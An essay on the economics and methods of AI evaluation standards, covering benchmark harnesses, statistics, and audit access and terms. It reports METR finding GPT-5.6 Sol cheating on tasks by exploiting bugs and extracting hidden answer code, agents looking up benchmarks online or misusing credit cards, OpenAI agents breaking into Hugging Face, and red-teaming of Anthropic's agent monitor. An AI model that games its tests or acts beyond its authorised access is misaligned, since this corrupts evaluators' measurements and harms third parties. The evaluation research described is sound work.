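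By the same arithmetic, the standard can save more than it costs. Many hospitals have no one who can design a good test, and a laboratory following a careful method may find faults that they would miss. If the laboratory's test lowers the chance of an undetected fault by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction is worth $2 million across the 400 pairs, a benefit that a comparison of checking costs alone leaves out.

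It also leaves out disputes over the result. According to Tassey, buyers and sellers of complex products often disagree over performance claims when they have no accepted way of measuring performance. These disputes raise prices and slow the spread of the technology. If they are common, *b* should be higher.

### How much precision is worth paying for

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise laws, which lawyers call rules, and vague ones, which they call standards. A rule usually takes more work to create because somebody has to work out its content in advance. But people have to interpret a vague law each time they decide what to do, and so does the judge who later assesses what they did.

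A law requiring triage assistants to be "reasonably safe" would be quick to draft, but every hospital would then have to work out what it meant, at a cost of roughly *b*. Setting a limit on missed emergencies and specifying how to test for it might take years and cost *F*, but hospitals could then apply it much more cheaply.

Precision is therefore a better investment when the same question comes up often. If more detailed drafting allowed the standard to replace another tenth of each check, the relying parties would save $5,000 per pair. The extra drafting would then be worth up to $2 million with 400 pairs, but no more than $30,000 in the smallest market, which has six.

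The cases also have to be alike. Forty emergency departments that buy the same kind of assistant can share most of a test. If one of them wants an assistant for divers with decompression sickness, the shared test will provide little evidence about whether that assistant works, and a committee would be foolish to spend $2 million on a standard for one department.

Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. A developer that can read the limit and the test method while designing its assistant can fix a problem early. If it has to wait for each hospital's questionnaire, it may learn what its customers wanted only after it has built something else. The cost model doesn't include the product improvements that come from a clear standard.

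Kaplow also separated when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be detailed, and a judge can apply a vague command crudely. Rules therefore don't have to be crude, although people often complain that they catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A triage standard could set separate limits for asthma, stroke and complications of diabetes, or for children and adults. The added detail would take more work to write and test, and whether it is worth that work depends again on how many people will use the standard.

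### How long the standard stays useful

Savings on individual checks take time to cover the cost of writing a standard, especially in a small market. Suppose 5 developers update their systems every year and 10 relying parties check each update. Separate checks cost $2.5 million a year. Even if a standard replaces the whole check, testing and reading still cost $1.6 million a year. The annual saving of $0.9 million repays the $3 million spent on writing in three years and four months. The standard therefore loses a net $1.2 million if it becomes obsolete after two years and saves a net $1.5 million if it lasts five.

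Writing a standard also takes time, usually about three years from first proposal to publication by ISO/IEC's own estimate. *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites this estimate. NTIA warned that formal standards work might lag behind the technology.

Some AI tests may not stay useful for that long. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Early models solved few Tier 4 problems, which left plenty of room to tell better models from worse ones. A benchmark like this becomes saturated when the strongest models solve nearly every problem, so that their scores no longer distinguish between them.

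If a benchmark became saturated two years after its launch, a standard built around it would be published a year too late, even if the committee had started work on launch day and kept to the usual three-year schedule. The committee would also correct mistakes more slowly than the organisation that runs the benchmark, which can replace a faulty problem without waiting for national standards bodies to vote.

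FrontierMath, however, is an imperfect comparison for most safety checks. It is meant to show which models are better at mathematics, so it stops being useful once they all score alike. A test of whether an assistant recognises a stroke remains useful even when every good product passes, because a hospital can still use it to reject bad ones. Such a test becomes obsolete if medicine changes, or if developers learn to pass it without making their products safer.

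Committees can also make a standard last longer by leaving out the parts most likely to change. NTIA gives the example of a standard that specifies how to measure a risk but sets no limit on it. However, such a standard covers less, because users have to judge the result for themselves.

In a large market, giving up detail to make a standard last longer can be a poor trade. With 10 developers, 40 relying parties and yearly checks, a detailed standard that replaces 90% of each check and lasts two years costs $7.3 million a year, including the rest of each check. A general standard that replaces half of each check and lasts ten years costs $14.1 million a year. The relying parties would do much better to pay for a new detailed standard every two years. But if each takes three years to write, the committee must start the next edition before finishing the current one.

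In such a market, a standard that replaced the whole check would save $16.2 million a year once written, so each year of delay costs more than five times as much as drafting the standard.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares four ways of making products work together. Companies can agree on a standard in a formal committee, choose separately and hope to converge, follow a leader, or keep their own designs and use converters. These paths differ in how likely people are to coordinate, how much time and money they take, and how they affect later competition and innovation. For a triage test, a large hospital group could lead by publishing its own method and refusing to buy anything that hadn't passed it. Smaller hospitals would get a usable method sooner, but they would have little say in it.

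### When people keep an old standard too long

A standard can also last longer than it should. Tassey notes that standardisation can make an industry more efficient while a technology is current, but also prolong the technology's life by discouraging investment in its successor. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of sharing a standard could trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one was available. In their model, this can't happen if companies have complete information and identical preferences, but it can if their information is incomplete, a result they called "excess inertia".

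For example, two hospitals might be deciding whether to switch to a new triage test. Each gets 3 points if both keep the old test and 5 if both use the new one. If they choose different tests, each gets 1 point because they can't share results. The second hospital sees the first's choice before making its own.

If each hospital knows the other's preferences, the first switches, knowing that the second will follow to get 5 points instead of 1. But the first hospital may be unsure, because the second may have built its records around the old test and refuse to move. If *q* is the chance that the second will follow, the first expects 1 + 4*q* points from switching and gets 3 by staying, so it switches only if *q* is above one half. If it puts the chance at 40%, it stays, and so does the second hospital, even if both would have preferred the new test.

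A telephone call would solve this problem, since the second hospital has no reason to lie about wanting to switch. Farrell and Saloner also studied how far communication can overcome inertia in general. Overcoming it is harder when preferences differ, as when only one hospital would have to retrain its staff. A review date written into a standard therefore has some value, because it gives everyone an occasion to say whether they would switch, and the risk of switching alone is smaller if they all change editions on the same day.

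### Paying twice, and paying to read

The model so far includes only one standard. NTIA says competing standards could appear, which would let companies shop around. Even if companies don't shop around, duplication is expensive. If half of the 40 relying parties insist on one standard and half on another, two committees spend a total of $6 million writing them, and the 10 developers spend another $6 million having their systems tested twice. Reading certificates adds $0.8 million, for a total of $12.8 million. The saving over separate checks falls from $13.2 million to $7.2 million.

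People also have to buy many standards before they can use them. NTIA found that the eleven ISO/IEC and IEEE documents cited in public comments to the agency cost over $1,700 in total. If each of the 50 developers and relying parties in the example bought the set, they would spend about $86,000 in total, little more than 1% of the $6.8 million.

The price matters more to people outside the exchange. A patients' group that wants to know what a certificate means has to pay to read the standard, and pay again for new editions, but saves nothing on checking because it never commissioned a check. NTIA also found that at least one draft, on assessing the impact of AI systems, was closed during its development to anyone without ISO/IEC membership or access through a national member body. The public could comment later, but by then a committee may already have decided which errors count and how many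 are acceptable.

### Measured effects in international trade

North's remark that institutions help determine the cost of exchange doesn't quantify the effect of a shared standard. For products other than AI systems, economists have at least measured the effect on trade. Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, built a database of about 1.1 million standards documents and compared it with trade among 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. They looked for cases where an importing country's standards body released a standard that the exporting country's body had released that year or earlier. They called this harmonisation, a broader use of the word than in EU law, where a "harmonised standard" is one written to support legislation.

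Countries that share standards may trade more for other reasons, such as being neighbours. Schmidt and Steingress therefore compared how trade changed after harmonisation with how unaffected trade changed. They also controlled for each country's total supply of or demand for each product in each year, lasting ties between two countries in that product, and anything that changed overall trade between the two countries. The simplest comparison in the study gives an effect more than 20 times the final estimate.

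After these adjustments, each harmonisation event raised trade in the product by 0.59% on average, about the same effect as cutting tariffs by 0.15 percentage points. The increase took about two years to appear, and trade in the affected products had shown no unusual growth in the four years before. When the study also controlled for tariffs, the estimate fell to 0.36% and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

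Such events affected 42% of the trade flows in a given year, so their small effects added up. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that they contributed 0.30 percentage points a year to trade growth, five times as much as tariff cuts over the same period. More than three fifths of the 0.30 points came from trade within Europe.

Exporters may lobby for standards that suit them, in which case the trade would cause the standard. Schmidt and Steingress therefore repeated the analysis using only European Standards, which national bodies must adopt and which a single country's companies have less influence over, and found an effect of 0.73%. They also used harmonisation by neighbouring countries to predict a country's own, assuming that its companies don't lobby foreign standards bodies. This gave an estimate of 1.4%, too imprecise to distinguish from the original estimate.

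French customs records show that the largest quarter of exporters benefited, with sales rising by 1.1%. The study found no significant effect on the others, and no sign that new companies started exporting. Schmidt and Steingress explain this by the one-off cost of changing a product to meet a standard, which only a company with large sales can recover. In the cost model, the developer with fewer than seven customers has the same difficulty, because its test costs $300,000 however little it sells.

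Prices and sales together suggest that the 0.59% came partly from buyers wanting the goods more, not only from cheaper checking and production. On average, French companies sold about 0.4% more goods after harmonisation and charged about 0.4% more for them. If production or shipping had simply become cheaper, competition would normally have pushed prices down. Companies would have sold less if meeting the standard had simply made production more expensive.

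In an earlier version of *No double standards*, Schmidt and Steingress (2019) stated that the effect on trade came mainly from higher demand, with lower costs playing only a minor role. That version put the effect at 0.67%, close to the later figure, but equated it with a tariff cut of 2.1 percentage points, 14 times the later one. Schmidt and Steingress had changed how they converted the trade effect into a tariff cut, so the tariff comparison deserves much less confidence than the trade effect.

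Buyers might want the goods more because they can trust them with less checking, which is the benefit AI standards are supposed to bring. The study has some evidence for this explanation. Harmonisation had a larger effect on products that vary a lot in quality or design, where a buyer has more to find out. Among the largest exporters, sales also rose after countries adopted common standards whose descriptions included "testing" (0.8%), "safety" (1.2%) or "measurement" (1.3%). Standards whose descriptions included "compatibility" or "network" had no clear effect.

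But buyers might also want the goods more because the goods are better. Many of the documents served several purposes, and the customs records don't show which companies adopted a standard or how many inspections buyers cancelled because of it. The study is therefore consistent with the idea that common standards save buyers work, but it doesn't measure how much.

There is no known measurement of how much shared standards save in AI verification, though a certifier or large buyer may have an unpublished one. Many organisations that commented to NTIA thought common standards would make audits more consistent and useful, but NTIA gives no figure for the saving. Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act cover what companies will spend, not what shared standards would save.

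A group of hospitals could measure most of the cost model's inputs. They would record how many hours staff spent on each check before and after adopting a standard, and compare the change with the change at hospitals that hadn't adopted it. They would also need to record which checks staff still made for themselves. Otherwise, a hospital that skipped the remaining checks would appear to have saved the most.

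The effect on undetected faults would be much harder to measure. If 1% of pairs had such a fault under separate checks and 1.66% had one under the standard, the hospitals would need about 4,700 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole market of 10 developers and 40 relying parties has only 400 pairs, and the same increase there would cancel the saving.

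## Shared test methods for AI systems

Relying parties can share one laboratory's test only if a second competent laboratory would have got much the same result. This is hard to achieve for AI systems because an evaluation involves many choices, from which copy of the model to test to what to include in the report, and changing almost any of them can change the score. A standard for a test method has to settle most of these choices in advance.

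### Choosing the model and the questions

A product name alone doesn't identify what a laboratory tested. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. The same version can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union warn in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) that a hosting company may compress a model to save computing power, or limit how much text the model can process at once.

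They advise testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This would catch a badly installed model. But if testers look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer, their supposedly independent results will drift towards the developer's.

The name of a test can be just as vague. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a well-known set of mathematics problems. The figure is accuracy on the advanced problems in a smaller version called MATH-500. A laboratory that ran the full set would get a different number and might wrongly conclude that one of the results was an error. Benchmark authors also correct faulty questions, so both laboratories need to use the same edition.

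### One model, two scores

Testing a language model requires software to send it the questions, give it any tools it may use, keep a record of earlier steps and stop it when the budget runs out. This software and its settings make up the harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal as they play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

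The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With it, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself during a game. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

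| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, so they differ in effort as well as harness. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort. Effort can move the score by 45 points on the Standard harness but hardly matters on the Provider Adapter, so testers who each used only one harness would draw different conclusions about its effect.

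Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the support its maker built for it. A hospital choosing between vendors would want the Standard score, but the Provider Adapter score would be more useful once it had picked a vendor and planned to use that vendor's software. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them, which is probably the best a standard could do too.

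Readers still compare scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as the outlet had in its own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best result was 8 times Sol's. The mixed comparison makes it almost 13 times. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score.

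### How hard to try

A poor prompt can hide what a model can do, so testers often try several prompts and settings first, a process they call capability elicitation. This makes scores harder to compare, because a laboratory that spends a month on elicitation will usually get a higher score than one that spends an afternoon.

The Network recommends always scoring answers the same way but is more flexible about how testers obtain them. Testers comparing prompts on a given model should hold everything else constant. But finding the most each model can do may require a different prompt for each one, so a standard can't simply prescribe the prompt, though it could prescribe how much time or computing power each model gets.

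Trying many prompts can also produce a high score by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with each of 20 prompts, and the tester tries them all on 100 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 points. If the 20 results vary independently, the best will be about 87% on average.

The usual protection is to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. The Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. With only 100 questions, the final test might have 25, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more. A standard would do better to set a minimum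 number of questions for the final test than a percentage.

### What counts as a success

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task had ruled out, which METR counts as cheating. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

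| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

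A standard could require everyone to use the same rule for scoring cheating, which would make scores more comparable. But METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories that both count cheating as failure could still report different scores for the same model if only one clearly told it what it wasn't allowed to do.

A shared test method also needs a rule for repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If a tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the model has an 89% chance of passing. That may be the right figure for a test of hacking ability, because an attacker can keep trying. The 20% figure fits the triage assistant better, because a patient with chest pain will probably ask it only once.

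### How many questions are enough

If a triage assistant gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the assistant's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. This assumes the questions are a random sample of the cases the hospital cares about. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,500.

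If a rival assistant scores 88% on a different set of 100 questions, the hospital can't be confident that it is better, because the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 10 points. Giving both assistants the same 100 questions makes the comparison more precise. If the rival gets 10 right that the first got wrong but misses 2 that the first got right, the difference is still 8 points, but the margin falls to about 7, because questions that are easy or hard for both assistants no longer add noise.

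Variations of the same test question can provide less information than an equal number of new questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a 51.6% error rate for emergencies, which would have a margin of error of about 12 points if all 64 responses were independent. But the responses were to 16 variations of each of only four vignettes. If each set of 16 provides only as much information as four separate cases, the margin doubles to about 24 points.

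Rare failures take far more testing to rule out than common ones. After *N* independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*, because at a true rate of 3/*N* there would still be about a 5% chance of *N* clean runs in a row. A hundred clean runs therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 3%, and it takes about 30,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs.

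A rule like that would also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 30,000 runs fails a third as often as the limit allows, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test. If the standard allows one failure, the test needs about 47,000 runs, and the same system has roughly an even chance of passing. If a physician has to grade each answer for $10, 30,000 runs cost $300,000, which was the whole price of testing one developer's system in the earlier example market. The runs also have to be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of ten emergencies wouldn't be enough.

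Better statistics can help with some of this. NIST AI 800-3, published in early 2026, proposes generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some questions being harder than others, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST found that in many cases this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

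### What the report leaves out

Shared test methods are of little use to a second laboratory if the first doesn't report the settings it chose. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the few settings needed to repeat each test. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing for 93.9%. On tests of agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, no result included all the required information.

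Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers had filled in none.

Cases like these are rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Several organisations had used the same metric in 181 groups of results, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, since the analysis doesn't account for sampling error. If a model's true score is 80% and two laboratories each test it on their own random sample of 100 questions, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time.

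Shared reporting formats address part of this problem. Every Eval Ever, a format and public repository for test results, has fields for who ran the test and for settings such as temperature. Software can convert results from several popular testing programs into this format. Evaluation Cards combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags missing information. But it doesn't penalise developers for leaving fields blank, and some omissions are deliberate. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

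### Tools and guidance that already exist

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. A test in Inspect has separate parts for the questions, how the model answers them and the scoring, and the program logs each run. The Network recommends Inspect or Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, because shared software avoids some programming errors and makes it easier for others to repeat a test. Both come with many public benchmarks. But Inspect standardises the software more than the test itself, since two laboratories can use it and still choose different prompts, tools and budgets.

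The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere introduced in 2025, runs agents from different developers through one common system. The first release covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. In most comparisons, more reasoning effort made agents less accurate. Kapoor and colleagues also searched the logs and found agents that looked up the benchmark online instead of doing the task, and agents that used the wrong credit card when booking flights. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed either problem. At $2 a run, 30,000 clean runs would cost $60,000, which may be affordable for a test that software can grade.

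AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, standardises the grade as well as the test. Version 1.0, from December 2024, tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons publishes a set of practice prompts but keeps the official ones secret so that developers can't train on them. Automated graders decide which responses break the rules, and the system gets one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". To get the top grade, a system must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its responses. The lower grades depend on how it compares with a reference system. A buyer can use the grade without deciding alone what score is good enough, but has to accept MLCommons' choice of hazards.

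The US government's contribution is mostly guidance. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider the researchers' findings on the reliability of agents. The international network's guidance still linked to the draft in July.

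ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft, released in August, that sets out a four-stage method to help organisations build customised evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital could use it to test an AI assistant under the conditions of its own night shift. But if forty hospitals each build their own test, they share only the method, and each still has to pay for testing.

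NIST also began a programme that month to test models on data their developers haven't seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme will start with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science.

### Testing the tests together

Governments have also run joint evaluations to find out what they need to agree on. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and ran a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that month. It has since changed its name and put more emphasis on the science of measurement.

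The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages and compared automated graders with human ones. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the automated results looked broadly similar across languages, with some outliers, but that people who knew the languages found errors in the results.

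The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants took tasks from public benchmarks, added new ones from Kenya, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. Two models served as agents, two others graded them, and human reviewers checked the grades.

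In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, human and automated graders often disagreed about whether an agent had passed. The average disagreement rate was about 23% for one grading model and 28% for the other. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the humans. If all of the first model's disagreements were in that direction, an agent that passed 40% of tasks under human grading would pass 63% under the model's. Using the same grading model everywhere would make laboratories' results more consistent, but it wouldn't correct these errors.

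A less obvious problem was that the rules for passing made low pass rates hard to interpret. Refusing counted as a pass on harmful tasks but a failure on harmless ones. On some harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it couldn't operate the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. UK AISI concluded that graders need to record more than pass or fail to tell safety problems from a lack of ability.

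The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office. All three began with the same two models, two benchmarks and settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Each then varied different settings. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warned that a stronger model might benefit. The models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the bugs may have caused some of those failures. The exercise covered only two models and a few variations, so it could identify settings worth checking but couldn't establish what they should be.

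The network's guidance of July 2026 takes up several of these lessons. It recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, running small trials first, keeping full logs, and reading the transcripts of failed runs. It does not cover tests of agents, for which it refers evaluators to other documents. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. So the institutes have agreed more about tests in which a model answers questions than about tests of agents, which gave them so much trouble in the third exercise. They also have not settled which recommendations a laboratory short of money can skip.

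### When testers agree on the wrong thing

A test can be repeatable, meaning that different testers get the same result, without being valid, meaning that it measures what matters. Two laboratories can get identical results by making triage assistants choose a letter from A to D, but the Sydney group's rerun showed that those results can be a poor guide to the advice patients would get in free text. A standard that settled only the choices above could therefore make a test very repeatable even if its results were misleading.

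Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers check articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for evidence that their benchmarks measured what they claimed to. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any. Most (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, for instance, often target ideas such as "harmlessness" that people define in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

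One example in the review is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses easy numbers, so a model's score may not predict how it does with larger ones. Every laboratory that used the exam could get the same score and make the same mistake. Two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are best read as rough.

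In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. But for several safety concepts, including bias and refusal of harmful requests, the models' rankings on benchmarks for the same concept often had little in common. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several things. Still, a standard that only required a vendor to pass "a recognised bias benchmark" would let the vendor pick one its model does well on.

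Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. For example, the results of one multiple-choice refusal test were more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of free-text refusal tests.

The same study includes a small check of repeatability. Three of its models and 14 of its benchmarks also appear in HELM, an older collection of results from Stanford. On ten of the benchmarks, the average correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. On the other four, which required free text to match a label exactly, it was 0.25. HELM had shown the models worked examples first, and Desai and colleagues hadn't, which probably explains the difference. Three models are too few for precise figures. Still, a standard can fix this kind of disagreement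 fairly easily by specifying whether to show examples.

The results for a bias test called BBQ would be harder to fix that way. One of its questions is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may have a gender bias, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Companies often publish that accuracy score as the only bias result for a new commercial model, so a buyer who uses it to find the least biased model may just be picking one that reasons well.

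## How one audit can serve many parties

A hospital can't tell from a score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, whether a model is biased or just reasons badly. An auditor who has examined the model might be able to tell, and the same audit could serve every other hospital that uses it. In the cost model, all of the savings came from this kind of sharing, because reading a certificate cost far less than doing a separate check.

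The hospital can rely on the report with so little effort only if others have done their work first. The developer has to give the auditor enough access to find problems. The auditor has to be competent, and a trusted body has to confirm this because the hospital can't. The report has to use terms with fixed meanings. If the hospital is in Toronto and the auditor is in London, Canadian authorities also have to accept the British body's confirmation that the auditor is competent.

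### Access by private contract

Suppose the triage assistant runs on a large general-purpose model from another company. The vendor can let an auditor test the assistant, but only the developer can show how it trained the model, what its own tests found and how well it protects the model from theft.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, at the end of 2025. They found that developers almost always negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. Regulators and the public rarely learn what the contract lets the evaluator examine or publish. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors.

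These contracts can grant different kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An evaluator may also need training data, internal documents or a version of the model without safeguards. Most evaluators had only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for days. Some faced strict limits on the number of queries, or a developer who changed the model halfway through the test.

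Two auditors might both report finding no evidence that a model can help with cyberattacks. If one spent three days with the public product and the other spent three months with the safeguards switched off, the second finding is much stronger evidence. A hospital that can't see either auditor's contract has no way to know which finding is stronger.

Confidential contracts also give the developer influence over the result, because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason not to offend the company that controls access to it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that frontier companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third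 Party Assessments* (2025) that its members use outside assessment "where appropriate".

Some evaluators have since worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

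The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing the evaluators' findings.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator and developer agree on terms before work begins. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain each refusal. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would state whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Contract templates would also save both sides from drafting an agreement from scratch, one of the costs den Butter expected standards to reduce.

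Even good terms can't force a reluctant company to give auditors access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without justification. Secrecy then counts against the developer, and the hospital learns that something is missing.

### The AEF-1 terms

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has drafted a set of common terms called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and draw on these provisions:

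| Subject | What AEF-1 provides | What could go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | The fee doesn't depend on the result | A developer pays more for a pass |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses them, including financial dependence on the developer | Readers mistake a dependent evaluator for an independent one |
| Methods | The evaluator chooses the measurements, how to draw out the model's abilities and what counts as success | The evaluator only confirms tests the developer knows it will pass |
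| Use of access | The agreement sets out rights, obligations and permitted uses | Disputes about access use up the time for testing |
| Reporting | The report identifies the evaluator, the scope, and any limits on access or publication | A three-day test looks like a three-month one |

The reporting provision probably helps a distant reader most, and it costs little. But disclosure doesn't improve the test itself. If a report disclosed that a test lasted only three days, a hospital would know to distrust the result but would have nothing better to rely on.

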